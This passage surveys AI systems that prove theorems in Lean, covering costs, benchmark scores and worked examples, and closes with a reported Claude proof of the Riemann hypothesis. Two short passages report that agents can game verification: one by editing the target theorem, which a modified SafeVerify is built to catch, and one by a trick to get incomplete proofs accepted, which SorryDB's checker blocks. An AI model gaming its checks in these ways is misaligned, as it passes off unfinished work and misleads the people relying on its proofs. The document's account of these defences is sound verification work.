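In another test, the researchers compared 128 independent attempts with a single attempt that the model could revise up to 20 times. On the 30 easier problems, revision raised Gemini's total from 6 to 11, while Goedel's fell from 3 to 2. Goedel's drop of one problem means little, but it clearly didn't gain from long revision as Gemini did. Goedel-Prover-V2's developers had found that correction helped, but they allowed at most five revisions. General models seem to benefit from many rounds of feedback in a way that current small provers don't.

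Kung and colleagues also gave Gemini a correct informal proof and asked it to translate the proof into Lean all at once. It still solved only 7 of the 60 problems. This seems to conflict with Numina-Lean-Agent's improvement from 4 problems to 11 when it was given informal proofs. A likely explanation is that an informal proof helps a great deal when the model can build the Lean proof piece by piece and have each piece checked, but little when it must write the whole proof at once.

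LEAP has also produced long proofs outside competitions. It turned roughly 20 pages of informal argument into more than 5,000 lines of Lean for one part of a problem Donald Knuth posed about dividing a network into three closed loops.

### Goedel-Architect: an open model for under $2 a problem

Some of the Princeton researchers who developed Goedel-Prover-V2 have since built a scaffold around a general model instead of training another prover. *Goedel-Architect*, by Chung, Cai and colleagues, uses DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose weights anyone can download. The model has 284 billion parameters but activates only 13 billion per token, so its compute per token is close to that of a small prover.

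Goedel-Architect first writes a blueprint, a plan of the whole proof that states every definition and lemma in Lean and records which lemmas depend on which. Separate copies of the model then try to prove all the lemmas in parallel. Each copy is given only its own lemma and the lemmas it may use, and can run Lean and search Mathlib as often as its budget allows. At the end of the round, every lemma is proved, disproved or still open.

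The model then revises the blueprint based on these results. It breaks hard lemmas into smaller ones, repairs or drops false ones, and adds missing connections, but keeps what it has already proved. Goedel-Architect can therefore change the plan around a difficult lemma, while Hilbert mainly splits the lemma further, which wastes effort if the plan itself was bad.

It solved 597 of 672 PutnamBench problems (88.8%) with up to four runs each. API charges, including failures, totaled $985.67, or $1.65 per solved problem. On miniF2F it reached 99.2% in one run. In these tests it received only the formal statements, with no informal proofs.

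To measure what the blueprint adds, Chung and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash in four ways on the same 200 PutnamBench problems:

| Method | Share solved |
|---|---|
| Sampling complete proofs | Under 7% |
| One agent with Lean and Mathlib search | About 55% |
| Blueprint | About 80% |
| Blueprint started from an informal proof | 92.5% |

Most of the gain came from letting the model use tools, and the blueprint added about half that amount. Starting from an informal proof helped further. In the competition tests that used informal proofs, Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger closed model, wrote them and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did all the Lean work. Together they solved 11 of the 12 problems on the 2025 Putnam.

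This result weakens the case for a small prover for anyone on a limited budget, since even the improved 8B Kimina-Prover solved only 25 PutnamBench problems. However, a small prover fits on a single graphics card, unlike a 284-billion-parameter model.

### PutnamBench after the full scores

By October 2026, four systems had reported solving all 672 PutnamBench problems, according to Manrique, Xia and Szeider (2026), in *SqueezeBench*.

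It isn't always clear what produced the top scores. When Requena and colleagues wrote their paper, the leaderboard's leader was Aleph Prover, from a company called Logical Intelligence, and no public paper or technical report described its architecture in detail. The scaffolds in this comparison are more open about their models:

| System | Models behind its main results |
|---|---|
| Hilbert | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Goedel-Prover-V2-32B |
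| AxProverBase | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Numina-Lean-Agent | Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 |
| LEAP | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Goedel-Architect | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
| Aleph Prover | No detailed public description |

Naming a model doesn't make a result reproducible for long, because companies withdraw or change closed models. Patrick Massot made a related objection to Numina-Lean-Agent on the forum, asking what "open source" could mean for a system that relies on Claude, Gemini and GPT. Of the systems behind the main results in the table, only Goedel-Architect uses open weights throughout.

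A full score can't show which of the four systems is best, or how well they would do on unfamiliar problems. Manrique and colleagues point out that the answers to such benchmarks are often public and may end up in training data. The risk grows as systems succeed, since the developers of LEAP and Numina-Lean-Agent have both published their Lean proofs for the 2025 Putnam.

PutnamBench can still distinguish between weaker systems, including every small prover tested on it so far. It also remains useful for comparing costs and for experiments, such as Chung and colleagues', that change one part of a system while keeping the model fixed. If valid proofs now exist for all 672 formal statements, none of them is false, though some may be easier than the original Putnam problems.

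SqueezeBench is designed to avoid saturation by using problems with no final answer. Each of its ten problems concerns a quantity that mathematicians know exactly only in small cases. One is the length of the shortest ruler with *n* marks such that no two pairs of marks are the same distance apart. For 28 marks, the benchmark's proved lower and upper bounds at publication were 536 and 585. To score, a system must propose a better bound and prove it in Lean, and the next system has to beat that bound. Unlike PutnamBench, SqueezeBench also tests whether a system can find a statement worth proving.

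Agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 improved all 20 starting bounds within an hour each, though none of their results went beyond the published literature. Agents running two newer models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, then improved 19 of the 20 bounds further. Manrique and colleagues tested only frontier models, so we can't yet tell from the benchmark how far behind a small prover would be.

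## Leanstral 1.5: few active parameters and long runs

Goedel-Architect relies on a general model with few active parameters. The French company Mistral AI has trained a model of similar design specifically for Lean, and anyone can download it. The company's July announcement, *Leanstral 1.5* (2026), reports that the model solves 587 of PutnamBench's 672 problems at about $4 per problem. This is the strongest evidence so far for a cheap, open specialist, but almost all of it comes from Mistral AI itself.

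### Light to run, heavy to store

Leanstral 1.5 is a mixture-of-experts model with 119 billion parameters. According to Mistral AI's model card, *Leanstral 1.5 119B A6B*, it has 128 experts (the blocks that the routing mechanism chooses between), and each token uses four of them. Those four experts and the parts of the network that process every token make up 6.5 billion active parameters, a figure often rounded down to 6 billion. Leanstral therefore does less arithmetic per token than the 8-billion-parameter version of Goedel-Prover-V2.

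Leanstral needs far more memory than an 8-billion-parameter model, though, because different tokens use different experts and all 128 have to be loaded. At two bytes per parameter, its weights take up about 238 gigabytes, compared with 16 for the smaller model. The model card's example server splits Leanstral across four graphics cards.

Leanstral belongs to the Mistral Small 4 family and accepts images as well as text, so it isn't an especially narrow model either. It is unknown how much of its skill in Lean comes from general training.

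### Learning to keep going

After further pretraining and supervised training, Leanstral went through reinforcement learning in two environments. In the first, it had to prove or disprove a given theorem, using Lean's error messages to revise its proof until it succeeded or its budget ran out. Goedel-Prover-V2's reinforcement learning covered only the first correction, which may be why it gained little from long revision in later tests.

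In the second environment, Leanstral works in a code repository, where it edits files, runs shell commands and uses Lean's language server, which reports open goals and errors during editing. Its tasks include finishing partial proofs and building the lemmas they need.

An agent that can edit files could cheat by changing the theorem, so a modified version of *SafeVerify* checks the finished file against a target file, much as Lean's reference manual recommends. It also rechecks every declaration in the file with Lean's kernel and rejects any axiom beyond Lean's three standard ones. Definitions must stay the same unless they depend on `sorry` in the target, so if a finished function calls an unfinished one, the agent may rewrite both. The standard version of SafeVerify doesn't recheck imported files.

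Long runs can also exceed the model's context window of 256,000 tokens, and Mistral AI recommends staying below 200,000. In its example settings, the agent compacts the conversation at 168,000 tokens, replacing the history with a shorter version. Lean suits this method well because proved lemmas stay in the files even if the shortened history omits them, though the reasons an earlier approach failed are easier to lose.

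### What longer runs buy

Mistral AI measured how PutnamBench scores change with the number of tokens allowed per attempt. Each problem got eight attempts.

| Token budget per attempt | Problems solved | Share of 672 |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 44 | 6.5% |
| 200,000 | 244 | 36.3% |
| 1 million | 493 | 73.4% |
| 4 million | 587 | 87.4% |

With short attempts, Leanstral performs much like the provers of 2025, such as Goedel's 32-billion-parameter model, which solved 43 problems with 32 attempts of up to 30,000 tokens each. Leanstral does much better only when it can work for longer. Raising its limit from 1 million to 4 million tokens added 94 solved problems. Earlier increases added more, but these 94 were over half of the 179 problems still unsolved. The gains shrink mostly because fewer unsolved problems remain.

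To estimate the computation, count two operations (a multiplication and an addition) for each active parameter and each token. If all eight attempts used their full budget, one problem would take

$$8 \times (4\times10^{6}) \times 2 \times (6\times10^{9}) \approx 4\times10^{17}$$

operations. This leaves out attention, the part of the network that compares tokens with one another, which can add a good deal when the text is this long. Apart from that, it is an upper bound, since an attempt can stop as soon as it finds a proof.

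The same formula gives about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations for Goedel's 32-billion-parameter model with 184 self-corrected attempts of up to 40,000 tokens. That model solved 86 problems, while Leanstral solved almost seven times as many with a similar maximum amount of computation. The comparison can't separate the effects of the tools, the training and the newer base model.

### Four dollars a problem

Mistral AI compares its $4 per problem with an estimated $300 or more for Seed-Prover 1.5 and $54 to $68 for Aleph Prover. If every attempt ran to the limit, $4 would pay for 32 million tokens at 12.5 cents per million. Mistral doesn't explain in its announcement how it calculated the $4 figure, and it offers free access through its own service, so the figure is better read as an estimate of running costs than as a market price.

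According to the announcement, Leanstral 1.5 also solved seven more problems than Seed-Prover 1.5. But Seed-Prover 1.5 solved a slightly higher share of the problems it was tested on, 580 of 660 (87.9%).

Another claim is that every higher-ranked prover either had informal proofs to work from or cost far more. Goedel-Architect solved 597 problems at $1.65 per solved problem, so the claim holds only if Goedel-Architect had informal proofs. Some accounts say its runs used only formal statements, but *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) lists the score as achieved with natural-language guidance.

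### Graduate algebra and Fermat's Last Theorem

Leanstral 1.5 solved 87 problems on the algebra set FATE-H and 34 on FATE-X, another algebra set, compared with 80 and 33 for Seed-Prover 1.5. The one-problem lead on FATE-X is too small to be meaningful. On FATE-H, Leanstral 1.5 did far better than Goedel-Prover-V2, which scored 2%. Specialized provers evidently don't have to be weak outside competition mathematics.

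FLTEval is closer to everyday work in Lean. Mistral AI's *Leanstral*, the March 2026 announcement of the first version, introduced it. The tasks come from pull requests (proposed sets of changes) to a project that is formalizing a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The model has to complete all the proofs in a pull request and correctly define any new concepts. The main results for the two versions and Anthropic's models are:

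| Model | Attempts | Score | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apparently 1 | 39.6 | $1,650 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Apparently 1 | 23.7 | $549 |
| Leanstral, first version | 1 | 21.9 | $18 |
| Leanstral, first version | 16 | 31.9 | $290 |
| Leanstral 1.5 | 1 | 28.9 | – |
| Leanstral 1.5 | 8 | 43.2 | About $240 |

The July announcement says that Leanstral 1.5 surpasses Opus 4.6 at one-seventh of the cost, which is where the $240 comes from. However, this compares eight attempts with what seems to be one. The March table labels Leanstral's repeated attempts and gives no such label for the Claude models. With one attempt each, Opus leads by almost 11 points. (The two announcements also disagree slightly about the first version, giving its score for eight attempts as 31.0 and 31.9.)

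Someone with a fixed budget might still reasonably prefer eight cheap attempts to one expensive one. That works less well for the new definitions, because Lean can't check which one is right. Without the known answers that a benchmark can grade against, a mathematician starting something new would have to read the candidates.

Mistral AI ran the March tests in its own scaffold, Mistral Vibe, and scaffolds can greatly change a general model's score. The first Leanstral also beat two much larger open models in those tests. It scored 21.9 in a single pass, while GLM-5, with 744 billion parameters, levelled off at about 16.6 and Kimi K2.5, with a trillion, at about 20.1. This is decent evidence that specialized training can make up for smaller size, although Leanstral may have been better suited to the scaffold.

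Opus 4.6 dates from February 2026, and stronger general models have appeared since. Ganguly and colleagues at Amazon Web Services put Claude Fable 5, with no extra training, into a scaffold called EasyProver. The agent can hand parts of a proof to copies of itself, each with its own context, and the hardest proofs used more than 300 copies. They report solving 669 of 672 PutnamBench problems in one run, 82 more than Leanstral 1.5. They don't give the cost of that run, so it isn't clear what the extra problems cost to solve.

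In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* announced a complete Lean proof of the theorem, which Claude had written largely on its own in 11 days. This doesn't settle FLTEval's tasks, because Claude followed a 1995 account of the original proof, while the formalization project is working on a more modern one, as its leader, Xena, explains in *FLT*. But it does make Opus 4.6 a poor guide to what frontier models can now do in this area.

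### A proof about running time

Mistral AI also describes two uses in software. In the first, Leanstral proved how long insertion and deletion take in an AVL tree, which stores sorted data. After each change, the program rearranges the tree as needed so that the heights of the two branches at every point differ by at most one.

The Lean code tracks time with a structure called TimeM, which attaches a step count to each computation. Leanstral used induction on the tree and worked through every rebalancing case to show that an insertion takes at most 48 steps per level, plus a constant. It then had to relate the number of levels to the number of entries.

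The textbook argument for that last part is short. Let *N*(*h*) be the smallest number of entries in a tree of height *h*. Such a tree has a root, one branch of height *h* − 1 and one of height *h* − 2, so

$$N(h) = 1 + N(h-1) + N(h-2) > 2N(h-2)$$

The minimum size more than doubles with every two extra levels. A tree with a million entries therefore has at most about 40 levels, and an insertion takes at most about 1,900 steps plus the constant.

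The idea is standard, but the formal proof took more than 2.7 million tokens and 22 compactions because every operation in the code and every rebalancing case had to be handled separately. Provers that stop at 40,000 tokens could not finish a proof this long. However, the developer chose to publish this one success and did not report how many runs failed.

### Looking for bugs in Rust

The second use was a search for bugs in 57 repositories of code in the programming language Rust. A tool called Aeneas first translated the code into Lean. Ganguly and colleagues explain that the translation makes possible failures explicit. For example, an addition that might exceed the largest number the machine can store returns either a number or an error, and a proof has to cover both cases.

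Leanstral then inferred what the code was meant to do and wrote properties the code should satisfy. It made four attempts to prove each property and, if they all failed, four attempts to disprove it. This flagged 47 violated properties, of which 11 pointed to genuine bugs. Five of those bugs had not been reported on GitHub.

One bug was in a function in the varinteger library that decodes zigzag numbers. Zigzag encoding stores signed integers as unsigned ones, so that 0, −1, 1, −2 become 0, 1, 2, 3. The decoder computes `value + 1`, which fails for the largest 64-bit number because the result doesn't fit. The program crashes in debug mode, but in release mode the sum wraps round to 0 and the program continues with bad data. Mistral AI argues that testing would typically miss this case, though trying the largest possible input is a common test.

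The other 36 flagged properties, more than three quarters, did not point to genuine bugs. A likely reason is that Leanstral inferred properties the programmer never intended the code to have. Someone has to sort the real bugs from the rest. The announcement doesn't say how many properties Leanstral proved, how many it left undecided or how many bugs it missed, so the search shows that the method can find bugs but not how reliable it is.

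Proofs about translated Rust remain hard even for frontier models. Ganguly and colleagues generated new tasks of this kind from programming exercises. EasyProver, which had solved nearly all of PutnamBench, proved 52.7% of a sample of 2,000 tasks, each within 30 minutes.

### Leanstral in other hands

Leanstral 1.5 seems to be the latest version as of October 2026, and no outside group appears to have published a rerun of its PutnamBench, FATE or FLTEval scores. The closest thing to an independent test is *Magenta* (Leang, Li and colleagues, 2026), whose team includes some of Pythagoras-Prover's developers. The paper presents a system that solves a problem in ordinary language, translates the problem and its answer into Lean, and proves the result. It uses Leanstral 1.5 as the prover and compares it with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the coding agent Codex.

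With either prover, the system verified answers to all 30 problems of the 2026 AIME. Leanstral needed less outside help. Its first submission passed for 42% of the problems, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its final proofs took about half as many tokens. But a single submission from Leanstral can involve a long run. Successful runs made a median of about 300 internal calls, and up to 3,000 on the hardest problem.

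Leang and colleagues report that counting these calls reverses the ranking. Their data don't fully support that claim, because Codex reports one call however much work it does internally. They acknowledge that the figures for GPT-5.6 Sol are only a lower bound, so it is unclear which prover used more computation. AIME problems are also much easier than most of PutnamBench. The test confirms that Leanstral works well in someone else's system, but it provides little evidence about the 587 figure.

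## SorryDB: unfinished proofs from working mathematics projects

Competition problems are short and self-contained, but a mathematician formalizing a research paper more often needs to prove an unglamorous step, stated in terms that may exist only in that project. *SorryDB* (Letson, Sarra et al., 2026) collected thousands of these steps and tested provers on 1,000 of them. The specialized provers solved fewer than the frontier models of late 2025 did. The only small prover in the test solved fewer than Lean's built-in tactics, which use no language model.

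### The gaps mathematicians leave open

Contributors to a large formalization project, often working in public on GitHub, may take months to fill the gaps marked with `sorry`. In a project on Carleson's theorem, a result about Fourier series, the number of gaps jumped whenever someone added a new section, then gradually fell.

Letson and colleagues, who include some of AxProverBase's developers, searched for gaps in 78 open-source Lean projects that had changed since January 2025. They kept a gap only if the project compiled and the gap called for a proof. They left out missing definitions because no program can check whether a definition is the right one. After removing duplicates, they had 5,663 tasks as of January 2026.

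One of the easier tasks comes from a teaching game about the intermediate value theorem, which says that a continuous function *f* with *f*(*a*) < 0 and *f*(*b*) > 0 is zero somewhere between *a* and *b*. In the unfinished proof, *c* is the least upper bound of the set of points in the interval where *f* is negative. The proof already shows that *f*(*c*) = 0 and *a* ≠ *c*, and the missing step is to show that *a* < *c*. Since *f*(*a*) is negative, *a* belongs to the set, so *a* ≤ *c*. Since *a* ≠ *c*, it follows that *a* < *c*.

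Other tasks may be impossible for anyone to complete. The projects include collections of open conjectures and of the Millennium Prize Problems, and some unfinished proofs in other projects may be of false statements. Nobody knows the highest possible score, so the results are useful mainly for comparing provers.

For the test, the team took the most recent gaps from each project in turn, which limited any one project to about 20 tasks. Of the 1,000 tasks, 562 came from projects that formalize particular theorems or theories and 216 from teaching materials. The rest came from libraries, tools and existing benchmarks, and a few concern software.

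A prover has to fill one gap, marked by `sorry`, which may be a whole proof or a single step. Lean must accept the changed file, with exactly one fewer `sorry` and the other gaps unchanged. The prover can't add imports or separate lemmas. The checker also blocks a trick that some agents used to get incomplete proofs accepted.

### What feedback adds

Each model made 32 independent attempts at every task. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash also worked in a loop like AxProverBase's, where they had up to 16 rounds and received Lean's error messages after each failure.

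| Model | 32 attempts, no feedback | Up to 16 rounds with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover, 8B | 7.7% | – |
| Qwen 3 | 8.1% | – |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 32B | 11.3% | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 13.2% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.4% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20.5% | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20.5% | 27.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash with library search | – | 30.3% |

Lean's built-in tactics solved 8.4% of the tasks. One of them, `exact?`, searches the library for a theorem that proves the goal outright, and was especially useful on teaching exercises. The paper gives two different scores for Kimina-Prover, one of them 6.6%, and both are lower than the tactics' score.

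Without feedback, Claude scored 4.1 points higher than Goedel. Feedback raised Claude's score by another 11.7 points, so it mattered far more for Claude than the choice between a specialist and a general model. The two effects were closer in size for Gemini Flash, which scored 9.2 points higher than Goedel without feedback and gained another 7.4 with it.

The Gemini figures isolate the effect of feedback better than the Claude figures, because some of Claude's gain may come from reasoning at greater length. If every task got all 32 attempts, the published token totals imply that Claude wrote only about 530 tokens per attempt without feedback, compared with at least 3,000 per round in the feedback loop. Gemini Flash wrote about 20,000 tokens per attempt even without feedback. In the loop, it solved 74 more tasks while writing less than 40% as much text in total.

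Claude and Gemini also scored almost the same on SorryDB, although Claude models had done far better in AxProverBase's tests. Bad imports had hurt Gemini's results in those tests, and SorryDB doesn't allow new imports, which probably explains part of the difference.

The specialists weren't cheaper per solved task either. Dividing each run's estimated cost by the number of tasks solved gives about $3 for Gemini Flash with search, $6 for Kimina-Prover and $11 for Goedel. The specialists' figures are upper bounds based on the cost of hosting the models.

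Together, the methods solved 35.7% of the tasks, 54 more tasks than the best single method. The tactics solved some that no language model did. A mathematician stuck on a gap in a proof therefore has reason to try several methods, starting with the tactics, which cost almost nothing.

These scores describe models from 2025, and frontier models have improved a great deal since. Letson and colleagues plan to publish a new snapshot every six months. They expect later snapshots to be harder, because mathematicians will use better provers to fill the easier gaps first, so scores from different snapshots won't be directly comparable.

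### The squared norm of a process with jumps

One task, from a project on Brownian motion (a mathematical model of random movement), is to prove that if every path of a random process *X* is càdlàg, then so is every path of its squared norm, ‖*X*‖². A function of time is càdlàg if at every moment it is continuous from the right and has a limit from the left. Such a function can jump, as a bank balance does when a payment arrives.

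The mathematical argument is short. The squared norm is continuous, so it preserves limits. If *X* approaches *l* from the left, ‖*X*‖² approaches ‖*l*‖², and the same reasoning gives continuity from the right. The difficulty for a prover is having to work from the project's own definition of càdlàg.

Goedel-Prover-V2 wrote an outline of five claims. It proved only the first, which restates that the path is càdlàg, and left `sorry` in place of the other proofs. One of the unproved claims, that the squared norm is left-continuous, is false for a process that jumps from 0 to 1. The error seems to come from confusing the existence of a left limit with left-continuity, so better knowledge of the library wouldn't have fixed the outline.

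Gemini Flash with library search tried to finish the proof in one line by citing a theorem that càdlàg functions stay càdlàg under continuous operations. That theorem would have been exactly what the proof needed, but the library doesn't contain it. The agent kept searching instead of building the proof itself.

Without the search tool, Gemini Flash solved the task by supplying the two parts of the definition directly:

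```
fun ω ↦ {
  right_continuous := fun t ↦
    ((hX_cadlag ω).right_continuous t).norm.pow 2
  left_limit := fun t ↦
    let ⟨l, hl⟩ := (hX_cadlag ω).left_limit t
    ⟨‖l‖ ^ 2, hl.norm.pow 2⟩ }
```

Here `hX_cadlag ω` is the known fact that the path labelled ω is càdlàg. The first part proves that the path's squared norm is right-continuous, using the path's own right-continuity and the continuity of the norm and of squaring. The second part takes the path's left limit *l* and proves in the same way that the squared norm has left limit ‖*l*‖².

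Search still raised Gemini Flash's overall score from 27.9% to 30.3%. In a project on the central limit theorem, for example, the agent with search found the library theorem it needed, while models that only generated text failed to reconstruct the argument.

### Were the specialists at a disadvantage?

Letson and colleagues suggest that the specialists did badly because they had trained mainly on competition mathematics. They also acknowledge that the provers had learned older versions of Lean and had been trained to prove whole theorems rather than fill gaps in someone else's file.

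Differences between Lean versions do affect results, though the size of the effect is uncertain. Goedel scored about five points lower on miniF2F when Li and colleagues ran it on a newer version of Lean than its developers had used, and most of SorryDB's tasks use even newer versions (4.22 to 4.27). The loss could be larger in projects that depend on newer parts of Mathlib.

A more serious problem for the comparison is that neither specialist was tested with feedback, which left out self-correction, one of Goedel-Prover-V2's main skills. It is unclear from earlier results how much feedback would have helped that model. Long revision didn't help it in Kung and colleagues' tests, but did after Li and colleagues trained it further on repairs.

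Goedel may also have reasoned less than usual. The token totals imply about 2,100 tokens per attempt, although its developers had allowed up to 30,000. SorryDB therefore shows that these provers do poorly when used without adaptation in a current project, but not why. Finding the cause would take an experiment that changes one factor at a time.

### The same mathematics with different definitions

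*TaoBench* (Taylor, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 150 exercises from the Lean version of *Analysis I*, a textbook by the mathematician Terence Tao that builds much of its mathematics from scratch. Each exercise was also restated with Mathlib's standard definitions. People with experience of both analysis and Lean checked the pairs and corrected 33 of the translations. The specialized provers had 128 attempts per problem, and the general models had 8.

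| Model | Mathlib's definitions | Tao's definitions | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover, 8B | 50.0% | 22.0% | 28.0 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 7B | 69.3% | 41.3% | 28.0 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 8B | 70.7% | 37.3% | 33.3 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 32B | 72.7% | 49.3% | 23.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.0% | 47.3% | 22.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60.7% | 46.0% | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 64.7% | 52.0% | 12.7 |

With standard definitions, Goedel's 8B model beat GPT-5.1 by six points, though it had 16 times as many attempts. With Tao's definitions, it was almost 15 points behind. An outdated version of Lean or an unfamiliar task format should lower both of a prover's scores, so neither explains the drop very well. The small provers seem to depend heavily on the definitions they saw in training.

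The backwards induction exercise is to prove that a property holds for every number up to *n*, given that it holds for *n* and that it holds for *m* whenever it holds for *m* + 1. Goedel's 32B model succeeded in 64 of 128 attempts with Mathlib's natural numbers and in none with Tao's.

One proof uses induction on *n*. The step from *n* to *n* + 1 splits the numbers up to *n* + 1 into *n* + 1 itself and the numbers up to *n*. Mathlib has theorems and tactics for that split, but Tao uses a new type of number that Mathlib's arithmetic tactics don't recognize. He defines *m* ≤ *n* on this type to mean that *n* = *m* + *a* for some *a*, so a prover first has to derive basic facts about order from that definition.

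The drop is much larger for problems that involve many new definitions. On exercises with no new definitions, the specialists averaged about 67% with Tao's version and 68% with Mathlib's. On exercises with ten or more, they averaged 6% with Tao's version and 53% with Mathlib's. This matters for research because mathematicians often invent definitions in their work.

Specialization doesn't fully explain these losses. DeepSeek-V3.2, a general model, lost nearly as much as Goedel's 32B model, and the larger Goedel model lost ten points less than the smaller one. The 8,192-token limit on the specialists' reasoning may also have hurt them more on Tao's versions, which often need extra lemmas.

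### Category theory and classical theorems

The LeanCat problems, on which AxProverBase did far better than Goedel, test a different kind of unfamiliarity. *LeanCat* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) formalizes 100 problems in category theory, which studies mathematical structures through the maps between them. Most of the problems come from standard textbooks. Proofs often depend on finding the right abstract concept in Mathlib, and calculation helps little.

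Without feedback, neither specialized provers nor general models did well. Four specialized provers solved between 2% and 9% of the problems with 32 attempts at each, and general models solved between 4% and 12% with four. The best specialized prover was DeepSeek-Prover-V2's 671B model. The smallest had 32 billion parameters, so the test doesn't directly measure how small provers perform.

Xu and colleagues then let the general models work on each proof for up to four rounds, with Lean's error messages and a search tool. GPT-5.2 rose from 7% to 24%, and Claude Opus 4.5 from 12% to 21%. AxProverBase later reached 59% with the same Claude model and many more rounds, which suggests that much of the early difficulty came from how people used the models.

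An experiment with Gemini 3 Pro separates the effect of feedback from that of search. The model solved 8% of the problems with four independent attempts, 12% with feedback alone and 20% with both feedback and search. With feedback, it could also read the problem in ordinary language, so feedback may not account for all of the increase from 8% to 12%. Search helped more here than in SorryDB or in AxProverBase's tests, probably because so much of category theory consists of knowing which concept to use.

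*TheoremBench* (Pham, Karimov and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence on small provers. It tested four provers of 7 to 8 billion parameters on tasks built from nearly a hundred classical theorems, with 64 attempts per task. It included no general models, so the results show what small provers can do on this material but not how far behind general models they are.

The three stronger provers, from the DeepSeek-Prover-V2, Goedel-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover families, each solved 5.3% of the main theorems when given only the statement. When the researchers added earlier results from the human proof to the statement as assumptions, DeepSeek's 7B model solved 26.3%, Goedel's 8B model 12.3% and Kimina-Prover 7.0%.

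One task about finite groups shows how much such an assumption can help. The task is to prove that the number of Sylow subgroups for a given prime divides the index of any one of them, *P*. The index of a subgroup is the size of the whole group divided by the size of the subgroup. The added assumption is that the number of these Sylow subgroups equals the index of a subgroup *N* that contains *P*. The claim then follows, because the index of *P* is the index of *N* multiplied by a whole number, the size of *N* divided by the size of *P*.

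When Pham and colleagues also included the supporting lemmas as tasks, the three provers solved between 22% and 46% of the tasks, mostly the easy ones. This resembles Hilbert's results, in which a 7B prover did useful work once a stronger model had divided a theorem into lemmas, except that here people had divided the theorems.

The proofs were also long. The typical successful proof from Goedel's 8B model was 16 times as long as the human one. Lean can check long proofs, but mathematicians have to maintain them when Mathlib changes.

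### A test that Goedel won

At least one test beyond competitions favours specialized provers over general models. *MathAdv* (Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues, 2026) contains 321 undergraduate and graduate problems from 13 fields, 298 of them stated in Lean. Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 21.9%, compared with 10.6% for GPT-5.4 and 5.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2. The first Goedel-Prover, a 7B model, matched GPT-5.4. However, the provers may have had more attempts than the general models.

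The Goedel-Prover-V2 in this test was the 32B model, and it could use feedback from Lean, while GPT-5.4 had to write its proof in one shot. In SorryDB, by contrast, only general models had runs with feedback. The systems with feedback did better in both tests, so neither test compares specialists and general models fairly.

Yet feedback doesn't seem to explain Goedel's whole lead in MathAdv. Yuan and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 in Codex, where it could use Lean and search the library, and it solved 21 problems that it had missed on its own. The published percentages imply that GPT-5.4 had solved 34 problems on its own and Goedel 70. Even if GPT-5.4 solved all 34 again in Codex, its total would be 55. This is the best evidence here that a specialist can still beat a general model that has tools, although Goedel is a mid-sized prover.

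The results by field support the idea that training on competition problems affects what a prover can do. Goedel was strongest in number theory and linear algebra, both common in competitions. Codex had the highest scores in combinatorics and functional analysis, and no system solved any topology problems.

Goedel-Prover-V2 was also sensitive to wording, as in TaoBench. Experts rewrote 30 of the problems so that they looked different but needed the same reasoning. Goedel-Prover-V2 solved six problems only in their original form and none only in their rewritten form. GPT-5.4 solved two only in their original form and one only in its rewritten form. These numbers are small, and GPT-5.4 had solved fewer problems to begin with, so there were fewer it could fail after rewriting.

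When Yuan and colleagues told the models in ordinary language which theorem or strategy to use, two general DeepSeek models improved, but two versions of the first Goedel-Prover, a specialized model, got markedly worse. A stronger model or a mathematician guiding a small prover may therefore do better to write the plan as Lean lemmas, as Hilbert does, than to explain it in words.

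## The Riemann hypothesis proof: research mathematics and independent checking

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. He found it with an internal version of Claude, a general model, and published it as about 17 million lines of Lean, roughly seven times as much code as Mathlib contains. No small prover has come close to a result like this, so it is the most extreme case in the comparison. The proof was also an unusually hard test of independent checking, and within a day people who didn't understand the argument had established that it was valid.

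### One line in Mathlib

The hypothesis concerns the zeta function. For a number *s* greater than 1, it is the sum

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots$$

and mathematicians extend it to every complex number except 1. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. According to the hypothesis, every other zero has real part 1/2, which would limit how unevenly the prime numbers can be spread. Lightly rewritten, Mathlib's version is:

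```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 →
    (¬ ∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) → s ≠ 1 → s.re = 1 / 2
```

The formal statement includes the condition `s ≠ 1` because a Lean function must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns the zeta function a value at 1 even though it is undefined there. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that produced this statement. The paper appeared 16 months before the proof, so Alpöge had no influence over the wording of the theorem he had to prove.

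### What Alpöge and Claude contributed

HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) summarizes the timeline from Alpöge's four-page note. By his account, the work began in earnest on 6 October. He tried several approaches that month, combined some of them into a breakthrough on 15 November, and reached a more general result the next day. He says that he set the direction and that Claude's mathematical ability far exceeded his own in the final stage.

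One of Claude's ideas concerned a chain of theta lifts, which are a way of carrying information from one family of highly symmetric functions to another. As IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports, Claude suggested making the length of the chain the square root of a quantity *X* in the argument. Alpöge also admits to a limited command of some of the mathematics, and Mint (2026) quotes him as publishing "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". (Mint also repeats his remark that the work filled more than 250,000 pages. He later apologized for a joke about that figure.)

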